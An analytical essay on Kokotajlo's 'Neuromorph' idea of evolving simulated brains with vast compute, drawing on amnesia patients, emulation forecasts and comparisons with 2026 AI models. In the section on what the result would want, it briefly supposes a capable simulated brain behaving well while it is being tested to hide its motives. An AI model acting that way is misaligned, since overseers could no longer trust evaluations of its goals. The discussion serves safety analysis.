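Cotra's report on AI timelines contains a similar calculation, known as the lifetime anchor. It takes Carlsmith's central figure for matching the brain's performance and multiplies it by the length of a human upbringing:

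10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 30 years) = 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra then multiplied this by a factor centred on 1,000, giving about 10^27, to allow for computers learning less efficiently than brains. One reason was that AI models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and another was that human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cotra gave the approach a weight of only 5 per cent, partly because companies could already have afforded such a run and hadn't produced anything transformative.

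Byrnes thinks the factor should be well below 1, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's work into computer operations, and a further penalty for human engineering would count the same inefficiency twice. Engineers who understood the brain's methods also wouldn't need to simulate neurons. In Byrnes's example, a programmer could replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm with a single line of code for a sine wave. The argument depends on the brain using a learning method that people can eventually understand, which Byrnes assumes without fully endorsing.

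That saving doesn't apply to Neuromorph, because it has to simulate the 30 neurons. At Kokotajlo's unrounded rate of 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a 30-year upbringing takes about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a hundred times Cotra's figure before the adjustment and a tenth of the figure after it, so the computation needed to raise one simulated brain is in line with other estimates. The rest of the 10^35 FLOP, more than 99.9999997 per cent of it, is needed because nobody knows how to build such a brain.

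Byrnes expects one or two full-length runs to be enough after many smaller experiments, as happened with GPT-3. Neuromorph's builders could similarly screen brains for a few simulated days and raise only the most promising. But some faults take years to show. If a flawed rule made the average synapse 0.01 per cent stronger each day, it would be less than 4 per cent stronger after a year, and the brain might seem fine. After 30 years, its synapses would be three times as strong as they should be, and it would probably have started having seizures some time earlier.

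If each generation instead inherited the memories of the previous winner, thirty generations would produce a 30-year-old brain with no extra computing. But every change to the plasticity rules would have to work in a brain that had learned under the old ones, and a bad change could destroy more in a more developed brain.

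## Intelligence without the person's memories: evidence from patients

A simulated brain would have to relearn whatever the scan failed to preserve. In the broad sense, memory includes everything people have learned from experience. This covers personal events, the usual meaning of the word, such as a wedding or last night's dinner. It also covers knowing that Paris is in France, how to ride a bicycle, and how to hear a stream of noise as words. Experience changed the brain to store all of these, so a simulation with randomly chosen synapses would lack them.

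The psychologist Endel Tulving sorted memory into five systems, which Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018) describe in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*. Episodic memory holds personal events, and semantic memory holds facts and the meanings of words. Procedural memory covers skills and habits. A perceptual system stores the shapes of familiar words and objects, and working memory keeps a few items in mind for several seconds. In Tulving's model, episodic memory depends on the other four systems, which can work without it. A brain could therefore lose its memories of personal events and still think, and some patients come close to showing this.

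### People who lost their past

In 1953 a surgeon removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes of H.M., a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. The operation took out much of his hippocampus, a structure the brain needs to form lasting memories of events. His seizures became much rarer, but from then on he forgot most new experiences within minutes or hours.

His intelligence did not suffer. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, give his IQ as 104 shortly before the operation, 112 two years later and 118 in 1962. They thought the rise might be due to fewer seizures. On a memory scale where the average is also about 100, he scored 64. He picked out 40 of 44 faces from fragments of black and white, more than any of eight healthy people of his age, who averaged 36.2. In a card-sorting test whose rule kept changing, he adapted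 well each time, but at the end he believed he had followed a single rule throughout. His IQ was still 112 in his early seventies, according to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*.

H.M. is an imperfect model for Neuromorph because he kept most of his old memories. He could describe his school years and early jobs, and his main loss was the ability to form new memories. A successful Neuromorph would have none of the person's old memories but would learn normally.

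After a motorcycle accident in 1981, a patient known as K.C. could no longer relive any event from his own life or imagine a future one. He could still use most of the facts he had learned before the accident, including facts about himself, and his language, reasoning and working memory were intact, according to *Memory as Social Glue*. His case suggests that adult intelligence doesn't require recalling any personal events.

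Intelligence still needs some memory. An IQ test asks people to define words, explain similarities and understand instructions, all of which they had to learn. H.M. and K.C. did well because H.M.'s operation and K.C.'s accident had spared that learning.

### Children who never had a normal memory

Some children suffer damage to the hippocampus at birth or soon after, usually from lack of oxygen, before they have learned any language or facts. Neuroscientists once expected such children to have severe, general learning disabilities. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem's team reported on three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged, one at birth, one at age four and one at age nine. All three had very poor memory for events, but they attended mainstream schools, and their language and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range.

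Elward and Vargha-Khadem report the same pattern in a larger group of 18 patients, who had an average IQ of 95 but an average memory score of 61. Matched healthy people averaged 108 on the memory test. The patients' hippocampi were 28 to 62 per cent smaller than normal. One patient, Jon, had learned what usually happened on his way to the laboratory without remembering any of the individual trips. He usually took a lift from the underground station, but one day it was broken and he climbed 171 steps. When he arrived, he had no memory of the climb and said he had taken the lift, because "I always take the lift!"

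This is encouraging for Neuromorph, because its builders might get the hippocampus badly wrong and still produce a brain that could acquire language and general knowledge. But an IQ score can miss serious problems in daily life. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that the children lose their belongings, get lost in familiar places, can't give a reliable account of their day, and depend heavily on parents and teachers. H.M., whose IQ was well above average, worked in a rehabilitation centre mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard, and after six months he couldn't describe the job. A simulated brain with the same fault might need constant notes to carry out a week-long project.

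Researchers disagree about how normal these children's learning is. Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, argue that people need the hippocampus for facts as well as events. An earlier experiment tried to teach H.M. eight uncommon words. Healthy people learned them in an average of 7.3 rounds of practice, but H.M. had learned none after 20, and the experimenters estimated that he would have needed 335. In laboratory tests, people with developmental amnesia also learn new facts more slowly than others, though they do better with repetition and when they only have to recognise the answer.

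The two sets of results are consistent if many years of repetition can partly make up for a missing fast-learning system. In that case, a Neuromorph with a faulty hippocampus could still become knowledgeable, but probably not in a single simulated year.

Duff and colleagues also describe a game in which each adult patient described abstract figures to a friend or spouse who couldn't see the patient's cards. The patients invented names such as "siesta man", and over repeated rounds their descriptions became quicker and shorter at the same rate as healthy people's. When the partner invented the names instead, the patients learned very little. They could build on associations they already had, but they struggled to learn arbitrary new ones. A brain with random synapses would have no existing associations to build on.

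### Losing general knowledge, or half the brain

Semantic dementia shows the opposite pattern to amnesia. As the front parts of the temporal lobes waste away, patients lose the meanings of words and eventually the knowledge of what everyday objects are for, although they often remember recent events fairly well. Tests with only 28 or 48 pictures reveal their difficulty in naming things, whereas H.M., who had amnesia, performed normally on a set of 105.

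Personal memory and general knowledge are not completely separate. In more demanding tests reviewed by Duff and colleagues, patients with hippocampal damage listed only about half as many features of common objects, such as a shirt, as healthy people did. They also made more errors on a set of 1,458 pictures. But they still knew what a shirt is, which suggests that most general knowledge is stored in the cortex, outside the hippocampus. The cortex is also where Neuromorph's builders would make most of their guesses.

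Surgery on one half of the brain shows how well the rest can rebuild lost abilities. When a disease confined to one hemisphere causes seizures that drugs can't control, surgeons sometimes remove that hemisphere or cut its connections. In adults, losing the hemisphere that handles language, usually the left, tends to cause severe and lasting language problems, but children can do much better. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) summarises results for six children who had their language hemisphere disconnected in Paris between the ages of 4.1 and 8.4. Their understanding of speech returned to the normal range over the following 3 to 8.3 years, but they remained weak at repeating words, judging grammar and producing sentences.

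"Normal" probably meant only a verbal IQ above 70, which about 98 per cent of people exceed. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis* gives that threshold for what are probably the same six children. The review also mentions a series of 40 patients in which those who kept their language hemisphere had better language and verbal IQ after surgery.

Earlier surgery does not always lead to a better result. Infants with hemimegalencephaly, in which one hemisphere grows abnormally large, often have surgery before the age of three. In previous studies, 70 to 92 per cent of patients had moderate or severe intellectual disability in the long term, according to *Hemispherotomy in Infants with Hemimegalencephaly*. These infants' seizures start very early, and their other hemisphere may be malformed too. The six children in Paris, by contrast, had developed normally for several years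 and had lived with epilepsy for an average of only 1.2 years. The health of the remaining hemisphere probably matters at least as much as the child's age at surgery.

For Neuromorph, these operations suggest that half a brain may be enough, which would roughly halve the estimated $350 million cost of a simulated year. They also show that a young brain can relearn language after losing the circuits that supported it. But the children relearned it with a healthy hemisphere that had years of experience and correct learning rules, and it still took them at least three years.

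### Slightly wrong everywhere

All these patients lost some parts of the brain and kept others intact. H.M.'s surgeon left the cortex undamaged except where thin suction tubes had passed through it. A scan that recorded the wiring but missed the strengths of the synapses would instead leave the simulated brain damaged throughout. Late Alzheimer's disease may be the closest natural comparison, because synapses disappear across much of the cortex and patients lose language and skills as well as memories.

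A simple calculation gives a sense of how quickly wrong strengths could distort a signal. Suppose the builders know every connection and whether it excites or inhibits, but not its strength. Let μ be the average strength and σ the standard deviation. If a neuron's inputs vary independently and the builders draw the strengths at random from the right distribution, the correlation between the signal the neuron should receive and the signal it actually receives is

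r = μ² / (μ² + σ²).

If σ is as large as μ, which is roughly realistic for cortical synapses, r is 0.5. Each further stage of processing halves the correlation. The table compares this with two other ways of choosing the strengths. The last row uses the correlation of 0.73 between size and strength that Schuhknecht found in mouse cortex.

| How the builders choose each strength | Correlation after one stage | After five stages |
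| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from a realistic range | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| The average for every synapse | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| An estimate from the synapse's size | 0.88 | 0.51 |

Real brains are more complicated than the calculation assumes. Neurons fire in groups, which could preserve more of the signal, and they connect in loops, which could make the errors grow. But the calculation gives a reason to doubt that an adult's perception or language would survive random strengths. It also suggests that the random details in Kokotajlo's proposal would be a worse starting point than plain averages.

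### Three possible results

A simulated brain's abilities at the start of its year therefore depend mostly on how much of the original person's learning the scan preserved.

| What the scan preserves | What the brain would know | What it would want | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiring and strengths, except those behind personal memories | Language, facts and a profession, but no event from its past | Mostly what the person wanted | Much of the person's work, if it could form new memories |
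| Adult wiring with the wrong strengths | Little that it could use | Perhaps distorted versions of hunger, fear and other basic drives | Possibly wake and sleep, or possibly only have seizures, until it had relearned |
| The general layout only | Nothing beyond what genes provide | Food, warmth and company, if the builders had modelled the right circuits | A newborn's reflexes at best |

When people hear that a scan might lose somebody's memories, they often imagine the near-copy in the top row, which would resemble K.C. but with a working hippocampus. A scanner is unlikely to lose only personal memories, because errors in measuring synapses would affect all kinds of learning. Personal memories might still be lost first, because decades of practising a native language may leave stronger and more widespread traces than a single event such as a wedding. If so, a scan with moderate errors could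 produce something like the near-copy. This is speculation, and the scan would have to be far better than Neuromorph assumes.

A model with adult wiring but the wrong connection strengths might not even behave like a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a modest level of success, "functional brain emulation", which only requires a model to produce a good range of a species' basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A model with badly wrong strengths might not reach that level, or might reach it and still be unable to recognise a cup.

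If the simulated brain took as long to relearn as the six children in Paris, 3 to 8.3 years, running it in real time would cost about $1 billion to $2.9 billion. It could need less time if the adult wiring helped, or much more if it didn't. The children's healthy hemispheres could already see, hear and control half the body, but the simulated brain might have to learn to do these things too.

If the scan supplied only the brain's general layout, a simulated brain with the right learning rules could still develop into an intelligent individual, but little about that individual would come from the person scanned.

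Kokotajlo's proposal falls somewhere between the last two rows, since the builders would follow the scan where they could and choose the rest at random. He expected the system to be about as good as an ordinary neural network at first and probably not human-like, and the evidence from patients gives no reason to expect more.

### What the result would want

Losing the person's memories would be less worrying if the person's character survived, and H.M.'s case shows that it can. After his operation he was still polite, even-tempered and amused by jokes, and he kept his old attachments. When an uncle took away some guns that H.M. had prized for years, H.M. rushed out of the house in anger, then calmed down once the guns were back in his room.

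But character depends on brain circuits as much as memories do, and damage can change it without lowering intelligence. K.C. had been an outgoing thrill-seeker before his accident. Afterwards he was friendly but quiet and rarely started a conversation. H.M. seldom mentioned being hungry, even when a meal was late, and did not complain of headaches or stomach aches. The surgeon had also removed most of his amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, which may explain this better than his memory loss does. The operation did not lower his IQ. Neuromorph's search would miss a change in what a simulated brain cared about, because its score would be based on intelligence.

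This undermines the main safety argument for whole-brain emulation, which is that an accurate copy of a kind and sensible person would already care about what that person cared about. Its builders would not have to write down human values completely enough to program them into a machine, which nobody knows how to do. The copy might still change once it could be duplicated, sped up or given great power, but its builders would at least start with someone whose behaviour they had seen for decades.

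A Neuromorph would have no such record. Its wants would come from drives built into circuits that the builders had partly guessed, from whatever the search had rewarded, and from its experiences during the simulated year. A search that rewarded winning games would favour brains that cared about winning, or about something that tended to accompany winning in the virtual world. Because its design is based on the human brain, a Neuromorph might learn kindness more easily than a program designed from scratch, but only if the builders' guesses had preserved the circuits behind human social feeling.

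Bostrom discussed this kind of system in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on advanced AI. He pointed out that an AI that borrows only a few insights from the brain could have a mind very unlike a human one. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary and online discussion of part of the book, he also thought a poor copy might match people on some tasks while being alien in other ways. Later in the book, he worried that work towards emulation could produce brain-inspired AI first, and that such AI might be the more dangerous technology. An emulation would inherit a person's motives, and engineers might design an artificial system so that they could understand its goals, but brain-inspired AI could lack both advantages.

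One reply is that the builders might learn enough about the brain to choose the system's motives. Byrnes has proposed studying the circuits that produce human social instincts so that engineers can build something similar into brain-like AI. This is a reasonable research aim, but it offers little help to Neuromorph, whose appeal is that nobody needs to understand the brain first.

A participant in the reading group suggested a different advantage, which is that if a search selects systems by testing their intelligence, its builders will know roughly how capable each one is and are less likely to be surprised. Another participant doubted that anyone could measure intelligence precisely enough to stop the search in time. Even a perfect intelligence test would not reveal a brain's motives, since a brain that understood it was being tested could behave well until the tests were over. Early generations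 would be too limited to do this, but the danger would grow as the search produced more intelligent brains.

### The brains that the search throws away

Kokotajlo's search would run up to ten billion simulated brains for a year each and discard nearly all of them. The simulated time could add up to 125 million lives of 80 years. If the brains could feel anything, the search might cause enormous suffering.

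Whether an emulation could have a mind is an open question in philosophy. Sandberg and Bostrom note that it could only if different physical systems can produce the same mental state, an assumption known as multiple realisability. Many philosophers accept this assumption. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, argue that an ordinary computer would feel almost nothing, however exactly it simulated a brain.

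In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed that, given this uncertainty, experimenters should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. A simulated mouse would then deserve the same care as a real laboratory mouse. He also suggested that experimenters could treat emulations better than living animals, for example by blocking the simulated activity behind pain without the side effects of a drug. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, counts the emulation of animal brains among the reasons to take artificial sentience seriously.

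Sandberg's rule is harder to apply to a Neuromorph, which isn't a faithful copy of anything. Many of the early brains would be silent or have continuous seizures. People normally lose consciousness during a seizure that involves the whole brain, so these failures may be the least troubling. Brains that half worked would be a greater concern, because they might feel fear, pain or confusion without being able to show it in a way the builders would recognise. Even if each brain had only a 1 per cent chance of having experiences, the expected total over the search would be 100 million years of experience.

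Having no memories of a past would not protect these brains from distress. H.M., who once said that "every day is alone in itself", became uneasy on a journey because he sensed that something was wrong with one of his parents, though he couldn't remember what or which one. He felt this worry even though he had forgotten it by the next day.

Blocking pain would prevent some of the harm, but it could also interfere with learning, since animals learn from pain what to avoid. Shorter trials would reduce the total harm, as would testing learning rules on simulated flies before anything larger.

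Builders could also pause unsuccessful brains instead of deleting them. Storing the synapses of each brain would take 5.4 petabytes, so one generation of 100,000 would take about 540 exabytes, and all ten billion brains would take 100,000 times as much. If the builders selected only the best brain of each generation, they would have to store or delete the other 99,999. This problem would be worst late in a successful search, when many of those brains would be nearly as capable as the winner.

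## What forecasters concluded, and how the route compares with AI as it developed

Kokotajlo wrote the scenario because he disagreed with one number in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, and he thought the date depended on that number more than on anything else.

Cotra, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, began with a probability distribution over the computation needed to train a transformative system with the ideas of 2020. To allow for better algorithms, she roughly halved the requirement every two to three years after that. Her probability that transformative AI would be possible by a given year was the share of the distribution that fell within the largest amount of computation anyone was likely to buy that year. With the median near 10^35 FLOP, this gave a central date of around 2050. In 2022 Cotra brought her own estimate forward to about 2040.

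Cotra's median of 10^35 FLOP means a 50 per cent chance that this much computation would be enough. Kokotajlo put the chance that at least one of his five projects would work at 90 per cent, and later at 80. Raising the probability from 50 to 80 per cent has a large effect on the forecast dates. If the 80 per cent is spread evenly over the 12 factors of ten between the largest projects of 2020 and 10^35 FLOP, the cumulative probability reaches 50 per cent after 7.5 factors of ten. That point is near 3 × 10^30 FLOP, about 30,000 times less than Cotra's median.

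Kokotajlo thought Neuromorph was the least likely of the five projects to work, but he still gave it more than a 50 per cent chance. If the projects had been independent, the chance of at least one working would have been at least 97 per cent. His overall estimate was lower, which implies he expected that if the projects failed, they would fail together for a shared reason.

### The critics, from both sides

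In a later review of the post, the blogger nostalgebraist liked the idea of fixing a budget and asking what it could build, but found the five examples unconvincing because they listed what would go into each project and left readers to assume that the result would be impressive. Skunkworks, for instance, amounted to using far more computing for engineering simulations, without saying what they would achieve. nostalgebraist also asked why nobody had tried a smaller version of Amp(GPT-7) with GPT-3. Shah's question about worms challenged Neuromorph in a similar way.

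Kokotajlo accepted part of this, replying that he had mostly described how the systems would be trained and could have said much more about why they would work. He had mainly wanted to draw attention to the disagreement with Cotra, and had hoped that critics would pick a design and explain why it would fail. Shah did that for Neuromorph, arguing that the design left too many choices open.

The criticism applies fairly strongly to Neuromorph. Kokotajlo did predict gradual improvement under selection, but the scenario's large numbers only show that the search would be long. They are no reason to think it would include a better brain.

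Nathan Helm-Burger took the opposite view in a 2022 post responding to Shah. He was about 95 per cent confident that a scaled-up version of the Blue Brain model would produce human-level AI if researchers suddenly had a trillion times more computing power. He gave only about 5 per cent each to two simpler approaches, a set of simulators for networks of spiking neurons and Numenta's brain-inspired software.

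He reasoned that a modeller who leaves out a detail may leave out something essential. Blue Brain's modellers had included every detail they could justify, so he was 97 per cent confident that they had captured whatever makes the brain intelligent, along with much that was unnecessary. He believed that a few well-understood changes would turn the rodent model into a model of human cortex, and that half a cortex would be enough, because children can recover well after losing a hemisphere. He allowed 15 simulated years for learning. He didn't recommend the approach, which he considered wasteful and possibly harder to interpret than other kinds of AI.

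Shah predicted that brain simulation would not produce human-level AI, and asked why anyone would use spiking neurons if ordinary neural networks needed less computing. Helm-Burger answered that better designs probably existed but that the brain was closer to a proven path. Kokotajlo wasn't convinced either, though the argument supported his position. He asked how to get from an estimate of the computing needed to a probability of success, and wanted a list of the ways a scaled-up Blue Brain could fail, with a probability for each. Helm-Burger replied that he had not yet thought hard about failure modes.

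That makes 95 per cent very hard to defend. A model can include a detail but give it the wrong value, and the Blue Brain model had never performed a task. The fly models suggest that wrong values matter a great deal, since shuffling the connection strengths stopped a simulated fly from feeding.

### When people expect a human emulation

The forecasts are for whole-brain emulation, which is a harder goal than Neuromorph but shares most of its technology. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, treated the arrival date as the latest of three dates: when a project can afford the hardware, when scanning works, and when neuroscientists can turn a scan into a running model. He ran the calculation 100,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random each time.

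The project's computing budget ranged from $1 million to $1 billion. Serious work on scanning would start within the following 30 years and take about a decade. The range for neuroscience was much wider, because Sandberg saw no good way to predict progress on a problem that nobody yet understood. Computing power per dollar followed an S-shaped curve fitted to historical data.

Among the runs in which emulation arrived, a quarter reached it by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4 per cent reached it before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. With a different set of historical data on computing, the median date moved only from 2064 to 2059, but neuroscience became the most common last requirement, at 51 per cent. The share of runs in which hardware never became good enough rose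 from 20 to 51 per cent. Sandberg warned readers to treat the results with great caution, since they mostly combined his own guesses.

The cost of hardware has since come close to his budget, at least for a moderately detailed model. The largest known AI data centre, built for Anthropic and Amazon in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and cost $35 billion, according to the research institute Epoch AI. That is $50,000 per H100 equivalent, including the buildings. At this price, the 20,000 chips in the 2026 memo's central estimate would cost $1 billion, the top of Sandberg's range, and the whole data centre has enough computing power for 35 such simulations. But Sandberg centred his guesses on a more detailed level, which he and Bostrom had estimated would need 10^22 FLOP/s. The arithmetic alone would take about 150 million H100s, nearly four times the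 forecast world stock for the end of 2026.

Schons expects an accurate model of a fly or a young fish in three to eight years, for around $100 million. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the 2025 report, gives a similar cost and describes the project as a way to learn how much each kind of data improves a model. If the project succeeds, Schons expects a convincing mouse model for about $1 billion in the 2030s, then a human one for tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. He thinks either of these later models could cost ten times as much, and that the mouse model could take ten years longer and the human model 20 to 50 years longer.

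Schons's budget for a human emulation assumes that prices will fall. He extrapolates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, which is more than his central estimate for the complete emulation. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because the builders will have to combine data from many individuals. They would be closer to Neuromorph than to a copy of any particular person.

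He names data as the main obstacle. Researchers can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would give 17.2 trillion, or 860,000 times as many. Even in the worm, the best recordings cover about half the neurons for a few minutes with the animal held still.

#### Before or after human-level AI

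The 2026 memo on whole-brain emulation concludes that a human emulation will almost certainly come after human-level AI, which is its most important finding for Neuromorph. The memo forecasts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. It estimates that emulation would take at least about another year, even with superintelligent help, because much of the work is physical and must be done in order. Researchers must first grow neurons and learn the rules by which they change, then test the whole process on a mouse, and only then cut up a human brain. Six months would be possible only if nearly everything worked the first time and somebody spent around $10 billion on equipment.

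Schons is more sceptical that AI can speed things up this much. He sees dozens of interdependent steps, many limited by chemistry, and lab skills that take people years to learn. The memo's year is therefore better read as a minimum. But this disagreement is about how long emulation would take after AI arrives. On either view, brain simulation is unlikely to be how AI first arrives.

### What the largest training runs have bought

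AI developers have never had close to 10^35 FLOP available. Epoch AI lists the training of xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Many of the best models took less computation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP, some of them far less, according to figures that the company published in December and IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. These figures include the later stages of training, as the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's largest models probably used more, and guessed that its next one would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

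The table converts these budgets into brain-years at Kokotajlo's rounded figure of 10^25 FLOP.

| Computation | FLOP | Brain-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaStar or GPT-3 | about 10^23 | 0.01, or about four days |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | up to 10^26 | up to 10 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 |
| Anthropic's next large model, Nesov's guess | 1.5 × 10^27 | 150 |
| Kokotajlo's full search | 10^35 | 10 billion |

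Training Grok 4 took one 200-millionth of the 10^35 operations allotted to the search. At fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach that total in about 12 more years. The 40 million H100-equivalents forecast for the end of 2026, all running at typical training efficiency, would take about 200,000 years to perform that many operations.

The middle rows understate how much hardware brain simulation needs. Language models spend most of their time on dense matrix arithmetic, which an H100 can do at a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. A brain simulation can't make good use of the chip's matrix hardware. If the 20,000 chips reserved for one real-time brain-year trained a language model instead, at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. That is half the number used to train Grok 4 and more than twice the number used for most of the year's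 Claude models. Training Grok 4 therefore took about as much chip time as simulating two brain-years, not 50.

#### What those models can do

In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

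AI models also speed up the research that produces their successors. The evaluation group METR studied this inside Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the finding.

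The same models are less reliable at ordinary office work than these results might suggest. Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Mowshowitz writes that METR's finding puts progress several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. He says a naive extrapolation suggests that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help, may be less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong, progress could run into bottlenecks, and the companies could stop or outsiders could stop them. If the extrapolation holds, human-level AI will probably come more than a decade before most of Sandberg's dates for emulation and about 20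 years before Schons's.

### The price of an hour's thought

A successful Neuromorph would also have to compete with these systems on price. The 2026 memo's central estimate is 20,000 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 per chip. If the brain ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of one hour of human thinking would cost $8,000.

| Thinker | Cost per hour of thought |
| --- | --- |
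| Simulated brain in real time | $40,000 |
| Simulated brain at five times real time | $8,000 |
| Senior professional | about $200 |
| One copy of a leading AI model on 8 to 16 H100s | $16 to $32 |

The last row is based on the memo's estimate of the hardware that a leading model occupies. It overstates the price of a single task, because one copy of the model normally serves many users at once. At $10 to $30 per million tokens (the word fragments developers bill by), a 2,000-word document costs between 3 and 9 cents. A simulated person who took three hours to write it would cost $120,000, over a million times more.

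The ratio is smaller for a long-running AI agent. If the agent produced a million tokens of reasoning and drafts before settling on its 2,000 words, the document would cost $10 to $30, and the simulated writer would still be thousands of times more expensive. The gap is likely to grow. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of language-model performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, no earlier transformative technology fell in price as fast. Much of the decline comes from better models and software, which would do little to lower the cost of a program that has to update 86 billion neurons whatever the simulated person is thinking about.

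A simulated brain could become much cheaper to run if most of its biology turned out to be unnecessary. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, the arithmetic would take about 15 H100s and cost $30 an hour, less than a person costs. One way to reduce the computation is distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate a larger system. According to the memo, this is plausible for the next few seconds of a brain's behaviour but much less certain for how its beliefs and memories develop over months. If Neuromorph succeeded at distillation, the result would be an artificial neural network, the kind of system the rest of the industry had already been building.

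The memo finds that an emulation would be worth its price only where somebody specifically needs a human, such as a trusted individual with known values. A Neuromorph does not preserve a particular person, so buyers would not have that reason to pay more for it either.

### Has computing turned out to be enough?

Most of the later evidence supports Kokotajlo's practical conclusion that people should expect transformative AI sooner than Cotra did. Under Cotra's assumption about algorithms, six years of progress should have cut the requirement from 10^35 FLOP to between 10^34 and 3 × 10^34. Systems trained with tens of millions of times less computation are already proving famous conjectures and speeding up AI research. They are not yet transformative in Kokotajlo's sense, and a training run is only part of what a developer spends on computing, but the gap is large enough to allow for both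 qualifications.

The argument behind the conclusion is harder to judge. Kokotajlo claimed that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with the ideas of 2020, but nobody has had that much compute or been limited to those ideas. Much of the progress came from new methods. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and completed tasks. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage, so it doesn't depend on the second, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

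Claude Sonnet versions 3.5 to 3.7, three models in all, had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability rose from 130 to 133 to 140, according to IT之家. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. Pretraining has improved quickly again since then, partly because developers get more out of each computing operation.

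This suggests that extra computing helped because researchers kept finding better ways to use it. It doesn't show that ideas replaced computing, since reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing too. The thought experiment excluded such improvements by holding ideas fixed, although a laboratory with 10^35 FLOP in 2020 could have tried so many variations that it might have found the same methods by chance.

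Of the five projects, today's systems most resemble Amp(GPT-7), the language model whose copies work together. Their success should raise estimates of Neuromorph's prospects only slightly. On Kokotajlo's numbers, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one project works and a 50 per cent chance that Neuromorph does, so learning that at least one works would raise Neuromorph's chance to 50/80, or about 63 per cent. The actual evidence is weaker than that, because it comes from different methods on a much smaller budget.

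Language models also had two advantages that more chips would not give a simulated brain. Their training data already existed, because people had spent decades putting text online, whereas researchers have to make every recording of a neuron in a living animal. Each word of that text also gave gradient descent an immediate error to correct, which a Neuromorph would not have during its year of learning.

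Nobody has tested the route directly, although the computing for a single trial has been affordable for some time. Epoch AI's growth rate implies that the largest training runs passed 10^25 FLOP, Kokotajlo's figure for one brain-year, in about 2023. Developers had good commercial reasons to spend the money on language models instead, so the lack of an attempt is only weak evidence that a simulated brain would fail to learn.
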